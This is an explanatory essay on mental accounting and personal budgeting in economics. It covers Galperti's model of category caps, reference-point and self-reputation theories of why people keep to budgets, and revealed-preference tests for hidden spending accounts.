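Suppose an investor must choose between two options for each of 50 assets, which gives more than a thousand trillion combinations. If her utility from the portfolio is the sum of her utilities from each asset, she can ignore the combinations and make 50 simple comparisons. Camara proves that for utility functions that treat the assets alike, this is essentially the only tractable case. Anyone who maximises expected utility and can always do so in a reasonable time must therefore choose as if she brackets narrowly. If she cares only about her total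 income, she must also be indifferent to risk, because no other utility of total income is a sum of utilities from each asset.

The proof relies on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that there is no fast way to solve some problems even though a proposed answer is quick to check.

When the choices are not alike, Camara allows a more flexible method called dynamic choice bracketing. In one example, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. The sunscreen and coat decisions affect each other only through location, so she can make each one separately for every possible location and then choose where to live. The method is fast as long as only a limited number of choices interact in this way.

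None of this makes narrow bracketing a good policy for someone whose goals cannot be split up. Camara shows that, for many such goals, no fast method can both guarantee a fixed share of the best possible result and satisfy the axioms of expected utility. A fast method that breaks the axioms can sometimes guarantee half or two-thirds of the best result. A person using it might seem confused to an observer, even though she is doing better than she could by following them.

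Camara's result applies to methods that must work for every set of options, including very large ones. It does little to explain why Ellis and Freeman found people bracketing narrowly in tiny problems, where a participant could check the combined result with a calculator.

### The planner and the doer

A person can also know what she wants and still fail to do it. Suppose an evening out on Friday would bring a woman 9 units of utility, and saving the money would bring her 10 units next year. On Monday both are in the future, and she plans to save. But if she multiplies all later utility by 0.8 when she compares it with something immediate, the savings count for only 8 units on Friday and she goes out. Economists call this extra weight on immediate rewards present bias.

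In 1981, Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled such a person as an organisation with a planner and a series of doers. The planner cares about her whole life, while each doer cares only about the one period in which it lives. The planner can make overspending less pleasant, for example through guilt, or set rules that limit what the doer may spend. In a later version, Shefrin and Thaler divided a person's money into current income, current assets and future income, and assumed that she spends more readily from some of these accounts than from others. The couple who borrowed at 15% to avoid touching their holiday home savings fit this description, because they paid extra to keep those savings out of the doer's reach.

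A planner who worries about saving too little has a good reason to protect her savings, but it is less clear why she would also set separate limits on spending for clothes and restaurants. If the doer spends too much in total, the obvious remedy is to put some money aside and let the doer spend the rest freely.

### Why the planner might cap each category

Galperti (2019), in *A theory of personal budgeting*, shows when a planner would want separate limits as well. A woman called Ann divides her income between two goods and savings. In the model, the planner and the doer have these utility functions:

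- Planner: θu(c₁, c₂; r₁, r₂) + v(s)
- Doer: θu(c₁, c₂; r₁, r₂) + βv(s)

Here c₁ and c₂ are her spending on the two goods and s is what she saves. The values r₁ and r₂ determine how appealing each good is this month, and θ determines how appealing it is to spend now rather than later. The present-bias parameter β lies between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning a stronger bias. The doer undervalues savings but agrees with the planner about how to divide any amount of spending between the goods.

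The planner chooses a savings floor and a cap on each good before she knows how appealing the goods will be. The doer then learns how appealing they are and picks the best combination within these limits. The planner knows her own bias, and Galperti assumes that Ann sticks to the plan.

In Galperti's example, Ann likes to shop for clothes with her friend Becky and to try restaurants with her friend Cindy. If she goes out with both, she enjoys both activities. She has £420 a month. In a month with Becky, the planner's utility is 8 ln(clothes) + 2 ln(restaurants) + 5 ln(savings). In a month with Cindy, the 8 and the 2 swap places, and in a month with both friends, both numbers are 8. The doer's utility is the same, except that β = 0.8 reduces the 5 to 4. Someone with logarithmic utility divides her money in proportion to these numbers, which leads to the following choices.

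| Month | Amounts in £ | What the planner wants | What the doer chooses if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Becky | Clothes, restaurants, savings | 224, 56, 140 | 240, 60, 120 |
| With Cindy | Clothes, restaurants, savings | 56, 224, 140 | 60, 240, 120 |
| With both | Clothes, restaurants, savings | 160, 160, 100 | 168, 168, 84 |

If Ann knew she would see only Becky, she would need no caps. With a savings floor of £140, the doer would have £280 left and spend £224 on clothes and £56 on restaurants, as the planner wants. Present bias alone is therefore not enough to produce category budgets.

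Being unsure how much she will want to spend overall also doesn't give Ann enough reason to keep separate budgets. Galperti shows that, under mild conditions, a savings floor by itself is an optimal plan as long as she knows the relative appeal of the two goods. This extends a 2006 result by Manuel Amador and colleagues for a single good. A cap on either good would push the doer into a worse mix of clothes and restaurants, so the same spending would bring less satisfaction.

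Choosing a floor is difficult when Ann doesn't know which friends she will see. A £140 floor is right for a month with one friend but makes her save £40 too much in a month with both. A £100 floor is right for a month with both friends but has no effect in a month with one, because the doer saves £120 anyway, which is still £20 too little.

Now suppose Ann keeps the £100 floor and also caps clothes and restaurants at £224 each. In a month with both friends, she spends only £160 on each, so the caps make no difference. In a month with Becky, the cap cuts her spending on clothes by £16. The doer could spend all of this on restaurants, but each extra meal is worth less than the one before, so the doer puts about £5 into restaurants and £11 into savings. Ann now saves about £131 instead of £120. Her mix of clothes and restaurants is worse than before, but the planner recovers a little over half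 of the utility lost to the doer's bias. If Ann sees both friends together often enough, this floor and these caps are the best plan she can make.

Sometimes the planner does best with caps alone. If outings with both friends are so appealing that the caps bind then too, the two caps together already limit Ann's total spending, and a savings floor tight enough to matter would make her save too much.

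A strong bias reverses the advice. If β is 0.3, the doer would save only £55 in a month with Becky and £36 in a month with both, so the £100 floor binds every time. In a month with Becky, Ann then spends £256 on clothes and £64 on restaurants. A £224 cap on clothes would move £32 into restaurants, which would worsen the split between the two and add nothing to savings, because the doer already wants to save less than the floor. If the planner wants Ann to save more, she should raise the floor.

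Galperti proves that this pattern holds in general when utility adds up across the goods. If β is close enough to 1, every best plan includes category caps that sometimes bind, and if β is low enough, every best plan uses only a savings floor. In between, the best plan depends on how likely the different situations are. Ann's plan depends on the bias she expects to have, so someone with a strong bias who thinks it is weak may set category budgets that a more self-aware person would leave out.

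### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Earlier studies found that people set budgets for jeans, housing, food and charity as well as for treats. If they used budgets only to resist particular temptations, they would set them mainly for treats. Galperti's theory can explain the wider range because the planner is worried about total spending, so a good can need a cap if it is more appealing in some months than in others, even if it isn't a vice. Costly attention can explain the range equally well, so this evidence does not favour either explanation.

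How strict budgets are is better evidence of why people set them. In Kőszegi and Matějka's main model, people spend the same on average as they would if thinking took no effort, so a budget is too low in some months and too high in others. In the self-control account, a planner sets caps to hold spending down. Heath and Soll found that people set budgets that make them buy too little, and Galperti argues that only self-control explains this. That claim is too strong, because people also set some budgets too high, and even a limit that is right on average will sometimes be too tight. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare people's limits with their ideal spending over many months.

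The explanations also differ in who they predict will keep budgets. Galperti cites a survey by Gerrit Antonides and colleagues in which people who thought mainly about the short term were less likely to budget than those who thought about the long term. The theory predicts this if short-term thinkers have a strong present bias. However, they may have tried to budget and failed. The survey did not measure how strict people's budgets were.

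In Abeler and Marklein's laboratory experiment, labels had more effect on students with lower cognitive ability, which supports the idea that separate accounts save mental effort. Self-control cannot explain the result, because the experiment involved no temptation and no saving for the future. But someone else attached the labels, and people may have other reasons for setting their own limits.

Thaler's example of a couple who like wine suggests that self-control is one reason to keep separate budgets. The couple will not pay more than a certain price for a bottle, yet they are delighted when someone gives them an expensive one. In a summary of Thaler's 1985 article, Martin mentions survey evidence that many people give presents that the recipients would not buy for themselves, such as flowers or expensive chocolates.

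One test of why people limit their spending on wine is whether they would rather have a £40 bottle than £40. Their pleasure at a free bottle shows little, because anyone who likes wine would be pleased. If they set the limit to save thought, they should prefer the bottle on some occasions and the cash on others. If they set it for self-control, they should often want more wine than the limit allows, and so prefer the bottle. In Ann's month with Becky, for instance, once she reaches the cap on clothes, another pound's worth of clothes gives the doer a sixth more utility than another pound in cash. A small gift of clothes would therefore please her more than the same sum of money, and the planner need not object because the gift takes nothing out of her savings.

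Guilt could have the same effect. Kivetz argues that people look for reasons to justify buying luxuries, and a couple who receive a bottle as a present have no purchase to justify. But if they set the limit because they were afraid of getting used to expensive wine, they should be wary of the gift as well.

A person may have both reasons. Pretnar and colleagues studied the weekly spending of low-income customers who used a North American bank's prepaid cards. They fitted a model in which people review only some of their budgets each week, because reviewing them takes effort. Some customers behaved almost as if they reviewed every budget, while others were heavily constrained in how many they could review. This difference was unrelated to income or how much they saved.

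Pretnar and colleagues then simulated what would happen if everyone could revise every budget every week. Some customers saved more and were better off, but many others used the freedom to justify spending more and ended up worse off, and a few went into debt. These are model predictions, but they suggest that a person who rarely thinks about her budgets may be protecting her savings without meaning to. Kőszegi and Matějka raise the possibility that people do this on purpose, by making plans they know they will not want to bother reconsidering.

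## What enforces a budget, and how it gives way

A person who rarely thinks about her budgets may keep to them because she doesn't think of breaking them. But temptation tends to bring a budget to mind. When Ann goes shopping with Becky, she wants to spend £240 on clothes, but her cap is £224 and nobody will stop her from exceeding it. Galperti assumes that she keeps to the cap, and admits that this is "not a minor assumption". If people set narrow budgets to overcome self-control problems, as Koch and Nafziger conclude in *Correlates of Narrow Bracketing* (2016), something has to make them keep to those budgets when their self-control is weakest.

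Economists have worked out in detail three reasons a person might keep to a budget. She may feel overspending as a loss, see it as a sign of weak willpower, or expect one breach to lead to a spell of overspending.

### Overspending as a loss

A limit or a goal can act as a reference point. *Goals as reference points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999; retold in the textbook chapter *Reference dependence*) gives the example of Sally, who aims to do 31 sit-ups, and Trish, who aims to do 39. Both stop, exhausted, at 35. They did the same number, but Sally beat her goal by four and Trish missed hers by four. By the same reasoning, a woman who spends £40 on going out will feel worse about it if her limit was £36 than if it was £45.

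Heath and colleagues found that people also show loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around goals. FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points* records one replication and rates it successful. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* reports the same two properties in runners' satisfaction with their finishing times, along with a sudden jump at the goal. If budgets work like this, the first pound over the limit hurts most and each further pound hurts less. A limit would then be good at preventing a small breach but would do little to stop one from growing.

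Koch and Nafziger (2016), in *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting*, calculate how ambitious a goal the fear of a loss can make someone keep. Suppose a woman is deciding how much of this month's pay to save. Saving £x takes away x²/200 units of enjoyment now and adds x units later. When she plans ahead, she wants to save £100, because at that point the last pound saved takes away as much enjoyment as it adds. On payday she counts later enjoyment at only half its value, so without a goal she would save £50.

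Now suppose she has a goal and expects to meet it. Comparisons with what she expected count as much as the outcomes themselves, and losses weigh 2.5 times as heavily as gains. If she saves a pound less than her goal, there are two effects:

- She keeps the enjoyment that the pound would have cost her and is also pleased to have given up less than she expected, so the benefit counts twice.
- Later she loses 1 unit of utility from the missing pound and 2.5 more from disappointment. On payday, these 3.5 units count as 1.75.

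With a goal of £100, the last pound costs 1 unit of enjoyment. Skipping it is therefore worth 2 units to her now, against 1.75, and she falls short. With a goal of £87.50, the two sides balance, so this is the most she can hold herself to. In general, a goal x holds as long as

β(1 + ηλ)b′(x) ≥ (1 + η)c′(x),

where b′ and c′ are the benefit and cost of the last pound saved, β is the weight on later utility, η is the weight on comparisons and λ is the degree of loss aversion. If λ were 1, the comparisons would cancel out and the goal would do nothing. With the values used here, anyone whose β is at least 0.57 could keep to the full £100.

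A weakness of this mechanism is that the disappointment falls on her later self, whose feelings she already gives too little weight when she decides on payday. The stronger her present bias, the smaller the goal she can keep, so the fear of a loss is least effective for the people who most need it.

A goal can restrain an impatient person even without loss aversion. Hsiaw (2014), in *Goal-Setting and Self-Control*, considers decisions about how long to wait, such as when to cash in an investment whose value fluctuates. Suppose cashing in costs £10,000, a patient owner would wait until the investment was worth £20,000, and an impatient one would sell at £15,000. In Hsiaw's model, even if gains and losses count equally, the impatient owner will also wait for £20,000 if she sets a goal and gives comparisons with it half the weight of the money itself. If she gives them full weight, she will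 wait for £30,000, which by her original preferences leaves her no better off than selling at £15,000 without a goal.

She must have set the goal earlier and be unable to change it when tempted. Otherwise she could set a lower one and meet it. Koch and Nafziger reply that lowering a goal also hurts, because she compares the new plan with the old one. How much this helps depends on how strongly she feels about a change of plan. In the savings example, if news about her plans carries a fifth of the weight of events as they happen, the largest goal she can keep is about £83. If such news carries no weight, the figure is £50, which is what she would have saved anyway. Koch and Nafziger apply the same argument to someone who tries to merge two accounts so that one can make up for the other. They assume, plausibly but without showing it, that she will still feel the loss in the old account.

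### Why narrow limits hold better

A weekly target lets a taxi driver go home early on Monday and promise himself he will make up for it on Tuesday. Koch and Nafziger show that a driver with a present bias may therefore do better with a daily target, although it leads him to work less on the days that pay best. They similarly argue that someone who counts crisps and meals in one account can excuse the crisps by eating a healthier dinner, but not if snacks have their own limit.

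People seem to use later good behaviour as an excuse to indulge now. Koch and Nafziger cite an experiment by Khan and Dhar in which 48% of participants chose an indulgent option over a virtuous one. When participants knew they could choose again the following week, 70% chose the indulgent option.

In this theory, a person needs separate limits only when one thing tempts her more than another. If two things are equally tempting, such as crisps and chocolate, she gains nothing by swapping one for the other, and a joint limit works as well as two. Koch and Nafziger suggest that this is why people separate household expenses from entertainment but don't have an account for every item they buy.

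Uncertainty also affects whether separate or joint accounts give the stronger incentive. Suppose a person works on two projects, each with an 80% chance of success, and puts too little effort into one of them. In Koch and Nafziger's model, she compares each result with every result she might have expected. If she judges that project by itself, she feels a loss with a probability of 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The project has to succeed for her lack of effort to show, and she has to be comparing it with a success. If she judges both projects together, the probability falls to 56%, largely because an unexpected success in one can hide a shortfall in the other. When success is less likely than failure, the joint account gives the stronger incentive. Most household spending is fairly predictable, which favours narrow limits.

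Evidence from goals supports this. In *Multiple Goals as Reference Points*, people who succeeded at one goal and failed at another felt worse than their separate reactions to each would predict, so the success did not cancel out the failure. In the online experiment in Nafziger and Koch's *Motivational Goal Bracketing*, participants did real work. Those who set daily goals aimed higher in total and worked more than those who set one goal for the week.

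The evidence for savings is weaker. In *Savings, subgoals, and reference points*, Colby and Chapman asked people to imagine saving $180 for an iPod. People said they would be more likely to give up a small purchase when the target was $60 a week, but only if the money saved would bring them exactly to that week's $60. This fits well with the idea that the weekly target acts as a reference point, but the choices were hypothetical.

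### A lapse as evidence about willpower

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) also start from the puzzle that nothing prevents a tempted person from taking money out of the wrong envelope. They answer that people don't know how strong their willpower is and judge it by what they have done. People remember whether they gave in to a craving much better than how strong the craving was.

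Suppose a woman decides each month whether to try to keep to an entertainment limit. Not trying is worth 3.5 units to her. Trying and giving in is worth 4. Holding out is worth 10, minus 4 for the craving she has to endure, which leaves 6.

While the craving lasts, it feels like 5.7 units to a strong-willed person and 6.35 to a weak-willed one. Holding out brings 6 units more than giving in (10 − 4), so by that comparison alone the strong-willed person holds out and the weak-willed one gives in. But the woman doesn't know which she is. At the start of next month, not trying will tempt her as if it were worth 5 units, so she will try only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she is strong-willed. If she remembers giving in this month, she will conclude that she is weak-willed, won't try, and will get 3.5 units next month instead of at least 4.

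That half unit can be enough to enforce the limit. A weak-willed woman who starts with at least 50% confidence in her willpower now stands to gain 6.5 units by holding out, more than the 6.35 she seems to lose by resisting the craving. If she breaks the limit, her later self again loses, this time by giving up on a limit that would have done her some good.

A self-imposed limit often fails when a person has little confidence in her own willpower. Suppose a weak-willed woman starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that her will is strong. She can't hold out every time, because success would then not be evidence of a strong will. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, she holds out about 43% of the time, so a success raises her confidence to exactly 50%. If someone else had enforced the limit in the first month, she would have learned nothing about her willpower, stayed at 30% and not tried in the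 second. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that outside control can leave people less able to control themselves.

It also fails if the weak-willed woman has less than a 70% chance of remembering the lapse, because she then has too little at stake to resist. So envelopes serve a purpose even though anyone can open them, because they make a lapse harder to forget.

Someone who overspends in a month with three birthdays may not know whether to blame the birthdays or her own lack of willpower. If she can judge such excuses reliably, she can allow herself exceptions for good reasons. When people can't judge them, the weak-willed will use them to justify overspending, and the strong-willed may refuse even good ones for fear of looking weak to themselves. Bénabou and Tirole use this fear to explain misers and workaholics.

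Some people seem to find their own rules too strict. Bénabou and Tirole describe experiments by Kivetz and Simonson in which about 25% of people chose a prize such as a massage or a fancy wine over cash of equal or greater value. Those who chose the prize explained that they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on something like rent. When the prize was credit towards groceries, 92% took the cash.

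Bénabou and Tirole knew of no study that tested self-reputation directly. The closest was an experiment by Kirby and Guastello with people who preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days. The researchers told them that they would face the same choice on four later dates and could choose differently each time. Knowing this led 33% to switch to the larger sum. When people also read that their present choice was the best guide to their later ones, 46% switched, though the increase could have been due to chance. When a single choice settled all five occasions, 84% switched. People therefore treat one choice as a sign of later ones, but they could do this without being unsure of their willpower.

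### When one breach leads to more

Someone who knows her own willpower perfectly can still fear setting a precedent. Suppose a shopping spree would give her 5 units of utility now but make her lose 6 later. If she gives later utility a weight of 0.7, the loss counts as 4.2, so she goes. But if breaking her rule would also lead her to overspend again next month and lose another 2 units, the total loss of 8 counts as 5.6, so she stays at home.

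This works only if she really would overspend again. Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015), in *Poverty and Self-Control*, treat a personal rule as an equilibrium of a game between a person's successive selves, so that each self wants to follow the rule if she expects the others to. In their 2012 draft, the most severe credible punishment for a breach is to spend heavily for one period and then return to the best plan she can sustain. The heavy spending is easy to carry out because her present bias makes it attractive anyway.

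The punishment for breaking a budget is lost savings, so it has little force for people who have none. Someone close to her credit limit can't overspend by much after a breach, so the prospect doesn't deter her. Bernheim and colleagues prove that, when present bias is moderate, no rule can stop a person from running down her savings if her wealth is below a certain level. Above that level, she can at least avoid running them down. Easier credit lowers the level because it makes overspending after a breach more damaging. Some people then become savers, while those who still can't keep to a rule fall further into debt.

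For the same reason, locking money away can backfire. A person who wants to save slightly more than she can lock up must rely on self-control for the rest. But because the locked savings are safe whatever she does, she fears a lapse less and finds her rule harder to keep. She would sometimes do better to leave all the money within reach.

One objection is that she could forgive herself after a breach and skip the binge. The binge benefits only the self who enjoys it, and if she expects to skip it, the threat won't deter her. Bénabou and Tirole raised this problem in 2004 as a reason to prefer their own theory, in which a lapse changes what a person believes about herself and deciding to start afresh can't undo that. According to *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025), the 2015 paper by Bernheim and colleagues deals with the objection by considering only rules that would survive such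 second thoughts. In that version, a binge lasts at most two periods.

Dong's own model is about addictive goods. Past use increases craving, so once consumption pushes a person past a certain threshold, she consumes more and more until she settles into heavy use. This happens even if she forgets the breach, because her craving has already increased. In the model, a person with a present bias can avoid heavy use only if she has such a threshold and does not cross it. An unexpected shock may push her past a threshold that permits moderate use, but not past one at complete abstinence. The model helps explain a rule never to gamble, but is less relevant to a limit on petrol or groceries.

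The theories imply different behaviour after a breach. If overspending is felt only as a loss, a woman who goes over her limit in May should return to it in June. If it damages her confidence, she should also become less careful in other areas, and stay that way for longer. Under the rules that Bernheim and colleagues study, she should spend freely for a month or two and then recover. Researchers could in principle use bank records to tell these patterns apart, if they knew what limits people had set.

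### How spending escapes a limit

All three mechanisms depend on a person noticing that she has gone over the limit. A daily coffee that she never counts against a budget causes no feeling of loss and no doubts about her willpower. The way she pays can also make overspending harder to notice. Bénabou and Tirole cite research by Soman in which people remembered their recent purchases much better if they had written the amounts on cheques than if they had used a credit card.

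Other expenses escape a budget because they could belong to more than one account. Dinner with friends might be food or entertainment, and a coat might be clothing or a present to oneself. Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman showed in 2006 that people are more willing to buy something tempting when its category is ambiguous and they can charge it to an account with money left in it. The woman who has spent £30 of her £36 entertainment budget on a concert can still go out for a £20 meal if she calls it food, because she stays within both limits and has no reason to feel bad.

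Some people set up an account to absorb unexpected losses. In his 1999 survey, Thaler describes a fellow professor, in finance, who decides at the start of each year how much to give to a charity. If he then gets a speeding ticket or suffers some other annoyance, he deducts the cost from the donation. If he plans to give $1,000 and has to pay a $60 fine, he gives $940, so his total spending is what he expected. He feels no loss because the charity bears it. This gives him peace of mind, but it also means the fine gives him no reason to slow down.

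A budget fails to limit a windfall, such as the online grocery coupon, for a simpler reason. The windfall arrives after a person has set her limits, and none of them covers it.

### How well people keep to budgets

Many people believe their budgets restrain them. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey by Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy of members of a large American pension scheme, in which 37% said they set a detailed budget. Of these, 45% said their spending would rise a great deal without it, or about one in six of everyone surveyed. These answers are guesses, and a person who has always kept a budget has little experience of doing without one.

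Experiments with envelopes provide better evidence. Soman and Cheema reported in 2011 that low-paid workers in India who set aside part of their wages in sealed envelopes saved more when they divided the money between two envelopes than when they kept it in one. A picture of their children on the envelope also helped. A worker with two envelopes who wants all the money has to break two seals, and so has to decide twice to break into the family's savings, even though the second envelope adds no lock or penalty. We would expect this result if each breach brings its own guilt or loss of self-respect.

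A budget can also influence people who don't keep to it. Marcel Lukas and Chuck Howard studied users of a British money-management app and reported in 2023 that people tended to spend more than they had budgeted, but the budgets still influenced their spending, even months later. People may set a low budget when they have already decided to cut back, so such data can make budgets look more effective than they are.

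### Hard, costly and relabelled limits

How much a budget matters depends on what a person has to do to get round it. The woman in the earlier example puts £64 in an envelope for food and £36 in one for entertainment, when the best split would be £80 and £20. The table shows where she ends up under three kinds of limit. Under the costly limit, she feels 0.2 units of guilt for each pound she moves. The last column is the difference between the shadow prices of her two accounts.

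| Kind of limit | Spent on food | Spent on entertainment | Difference in shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: she never moves money | £64 | £36 | 0.42 |
| Costly: moving £1 costs 0.2 units | £73 | £27 | 0.20 |
| Relabelled: she can call £16 of meals entertainment | £80 | £20 | 0 |

If she can exceed the limit but feels guilty doing so, she moves about £9 from entertainment to food, stopping when another pound would be worth only 0.2 units more in food. The difference can't stay above 0.2, which also limits how much anyone else could gain by trading with her. If she can relabel £16 of restaurant meals as entertainment, she reaches the best split without guilt, and both envelopes appear to be within budget.

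A purely mental limit is rarely absolute. In Hastings and Shapiro's model of food stamp spending, for example, households can depart from their usual level but mildly dislike doing so. People sometimes pay to make a limit harder to break. According to Bénabou and Tirole, Wertenbroch found that products such as regular cigarettes and full-fat foods come in smaller packs than their lighter versions, and that the small packs sell at a premium. A smoker who buys one packet at a time pays more for each cigarette, but has to go back to the shop to exceed her ration.

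Relabelling helped the woman with the envelopes because her limits were in the wrong place. It does harm when a limit is meant for self-control. In a month with Becky, Ann has plenty of room under her restaurant cap. If she counts a £16 scarf as part of the cost of an evening out, she can buy all the clothes she wants, and she loses the extra saving that her clothes cap was meant to produce. Her savings floor is harder to get round because all her spending counts against it, whatever she calls the scarf.

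## What consistency inside each account implies for choices as a whole

An observer can see what a person bought and at what prices, but can rarely see her budgets, so he must infer from the purchases and prices whether she was spending from one budget or several. Economists have long had a test for one budget. *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting* (Blow and Crawford, 2026) extends it to accounts that the observer can't see.

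### The test for a single budget

If a woman buys one basket of goods when she could have had another for the same money or less, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more, because she could have bought the other and had money left over. Her purchases pass GARP if these inferences never contradict each other. For instance, they fail if they reveal that she likes A at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C more than A.

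Anyone who maximises one utility function under one budget will pass, as long as she always wants more. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that the reverse is also true. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the theorem, which shows that three statements about a record of purchases are equivalent:

- The purchases pass GARP.
- There is a number U and a positive number λ for each month such that, for every pair of months s and t, Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ).
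- A continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good explains all the purchases.

Here qₜ is the basket she bought in month t and pₜ is the list of prices that month, so pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) is how much more the basket from month s would have cost in month t. Concave means, roughly, that extra units of a good add less and less utility. The number λ is the shadow price of her budget. If λ is 1.12, as it was for the woman who divided £100 in the best way, a basket that costs £10 less must give her at least 11.2 fewer units of utility. Otherwise she could have gained by moving a little way towards that basket and spending the saving on something else.

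The theorem means that GARP captures everything utility maximisation implies for a record of this kind. No such record can show that a person's marginal utility rises, for example, because a concave function will explain any purchases that satisfy GARP. The theorem has to assume that she wants more, since any purchases would be consistent with utility maximisation if she did not care what she had.

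### Food and fun

Suppose a woman makes these purchases in two months:

| | Price of food | Price of fun | Units bought | Cost of her basket | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | £1 | £2 | 20 food, 40 fun | £100 | £80 |
| June | £2 | £1 | 40 food, 20 fun | £100 | £80 |

In May she reveals that she prefers May's basket to June's, and in June she reveals the opposite, so her choices violate GARP. Afriat's inequalities lead to the same contradiction. They require June's basket to be worth less to her than May's by at least 20 times May's shadow price, and May's basket to be worth less than June's by at least 20 times June's shadow price, so no utility function can satisfy both.

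Separate budgets explain her purchases. Suppose she allowed herself £20 for food and £80 for fun in May, and £80 for food and £20 for fun in June. At May's prices, the food in June's basket would have cost £40, twice her May food budget. At June's prices, the fun in May's basket would have cost £40, twice her June fun budget. She could not have bought either basket in the other month without exceeding a budget, so her choices reveal no contradiction.

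### Hidden accounts

Blow and Crawford call the simplest version of this idea pure mental accounting. A person has one utility function over all goods, but each good belongs permanently to one account and each account has its own spending limit. The limits can change from month to month. The observer knows neither the limits nor which goods go together. Blow and Crawford prove that such a person could have made a given set of purchases if and only if, for some grouping of the goods, there are numbers that satisfy

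Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + Σₘ λₜᵐ pₜᵐ·(qₛᵐ − qₜᵐ),

where m labels the accounts, Σₘ means adding up over them, and every λ is positive. The only change from Afriat's inequality is that each account now has a shadow price of its own in each month, as the woman's envelopes did.

In the food and fun example, suppose each item adds one unit of utility. Both baskets contain 60 items, so they are equally good. In May a pound buys one unit of food or half a unit of fun, so the shadow prices are 1 for food and 0.5 for fun. At May's prices, June's basket would have cost £20 more from the food account and £40 less from the fun account. Weighted by the shadow prices, these differences sum to 20 × 1 − 40 × 0.5 = 0, because the baskets are equally good. In June the shadow prices are 0.5 for food and 1 for fun, and the sum is again zero.

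This success means little, because purchases of two goods in two accounts can never fail the test. Whenever each good has its own account, an observer can take utility to be the total number of items and set each shadow price to one divided by the good's price. Within each account, the person only decides whether to spend the money.

At the other extreme, if all the goods are in one account, there is one shadow price each month and the condition is again GARP, so ordinary utility maximisation is a special case of mental accounting. Evidence against accounts is possible only between these extremes, when the grouping is stable and has at least two accounts, one of which contains at least two goods.

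### Accounts that can fail

Blow and Crawford also study separable accounts, in which a person's trade-offs within one account do not depend on what she buys from the others. This is the weak separability that Strotz and Gorman used in their theory of two-stage budgeting. Each account now has its own utility numbers as well as its own shadow prices:

Uₛᵐ ≤ Uₜᵐ + λₜᵐ pₜᵐ·(qₛᵐ − qₜᵐ) for every account m.

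By Afriat's theorem, these inequalities have a solution exactly when the purchases in each account, taken separately, satisfy GARP, regardless of how she divides her money between accounts.

Now suppose the woman buys bread and pizza in the same pattern as food and fun. She buys 20 loaves at £1 and 40 pizzas at £2 in May, then 40 loaves at £2 and 20 pizzas at £1 in June. She also rents 10 films at £1 each in both months. There are five ways to group three goods.

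| Grouping | Could accounts explain her purchases? |
|---|---|
| All three together | No |
| Bread and pizza together, films apart | No |
| Bread and films together, pizza apart | Yes |
| Pizza and films together, bread apart | Yes |
| Each good in its own account | Yes, as for any purchases |

Her purchases are inconsistent with the second grouping, although it is the most natural one. In May she spent £100 from her food account when she could have bought June's bread and pizza for £80, and in June she could have bought May's bread and pizza for £80. A limit on films does not explain these choices. They are consistent only if bread and pizza are in different accounts.

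Pure and separable accounts give the same answers in this example, but they can differ if her other purchases change. Suppose she rents 30 films in May instead of 10, and likes pizza with a film. She may then reasonably want more pizza in May, even though it costs more. The purchases in her food account still fail GARP, which refutes separable accounts with this grouping, but pure accounts allow films to affect her taste for pizza. The inequalities for pure accounts hold if, for example, a pound is worth 3 units in June's film account and 1 unit otherwise, and May's purchases as a whole are worth 40 units more than June's.

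A contradiction inside one account therefore rules out separable accounts with that grouping. It rules out pure accounts only if changes in the other accounts can't make up for it.

### Income with a label

Blow and Crawford's model of labelled income covers payments such as the Winter Fuel Payment. The recipient feels obliged to spend at least the labelled sum on the goods it names, but otherwise has a single budget. If A stands for those goods, the condition is

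Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) − μₜ pₜᴬ·(qₛᴬ − qₜᴬ),

where μ is zero whenever she spends more on A than the labelled sum, and otherwise zero or positive. (Blow and Crawford print a plus sign before μ, but a minimum on spending implies a minus, because it makes a person buy labelled goods past the point where they are worth the money to her.)

The multiplier μ measures how strongly the label constrains spending. Suppose a pensioner would normally spend £200 on fuel but feels she must spend all of a £250 payment on it. If the last pound she spends on fuel brings 0.7 units of utility and the last pound she spends elsewhere brings 1 unit, μ is the difference, 0.3. For a pensioner who would spend £600 on fuel anyway, μ is zero and the label does not change her spending.

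The model therefore fits poorly with some of the best evidence on earmarked money. In Hastings and Shapiro's study, food stamps raised food spending even among households that already spent more on food than the benefits covered. These households would have met the minimum anyway, so μ should have been zero. Their behaviour fits better with a mild reluctance to depart from a usual level of food spending, as in the study's own model.

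A GARP test might not detect the effect of a label either. Suppose prices stay the same and a woman spends £100 in each of two months, but in the second month £30 of her income is labelled for food. She spends £50 on food in the first month and £65 in the second. Because the two baskets cost the same, GARP allows her to be indifferent between them. Her choices would violate the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), a stricter condition that, as Dziewulski and colleagues explain, applies to a consumer who has a single best basket for each budget.

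### When the split must also make sense

A rational person may also divide her money into categories before shopping, as in two-stage budgeting, but she has to choose the split between categories as carefully as the purchases within them. Blow and Crawford compare their accounts with two rational benchmarks, both based on Varian's *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour* (1983).

In the additive benchmark, total utility is the sum of the utilities from each account. The condition, after correcting a slip in which Blow and Crawford swap the two utility numbers, is

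Uₛᵐ ≤ Uₜᵐ + λₜ pₜᵐ·(qₛᵐ − qₜᵐ) for every account m.

This condition looks almost the same as the one for separable accounts, but λ no longer has the index m. All the accounts share one shadow price each month, because a person who has divided her money well cannot gain by moving a pound from one account to another.

The woman who bought food and fun passes the test for separable accounts but fails this one. She bought twice as much food in June as in May, although its price had doubled. If her tastes were the same, money must have been worth no more than half as much to her in June as in May. But she also bought twice as much fun in May, when it cost twice as much, so money must have been worth no more than half as much to her in May as in June. A separate shadow price for each account can explain her choices, but a shadow price common to both cannot.

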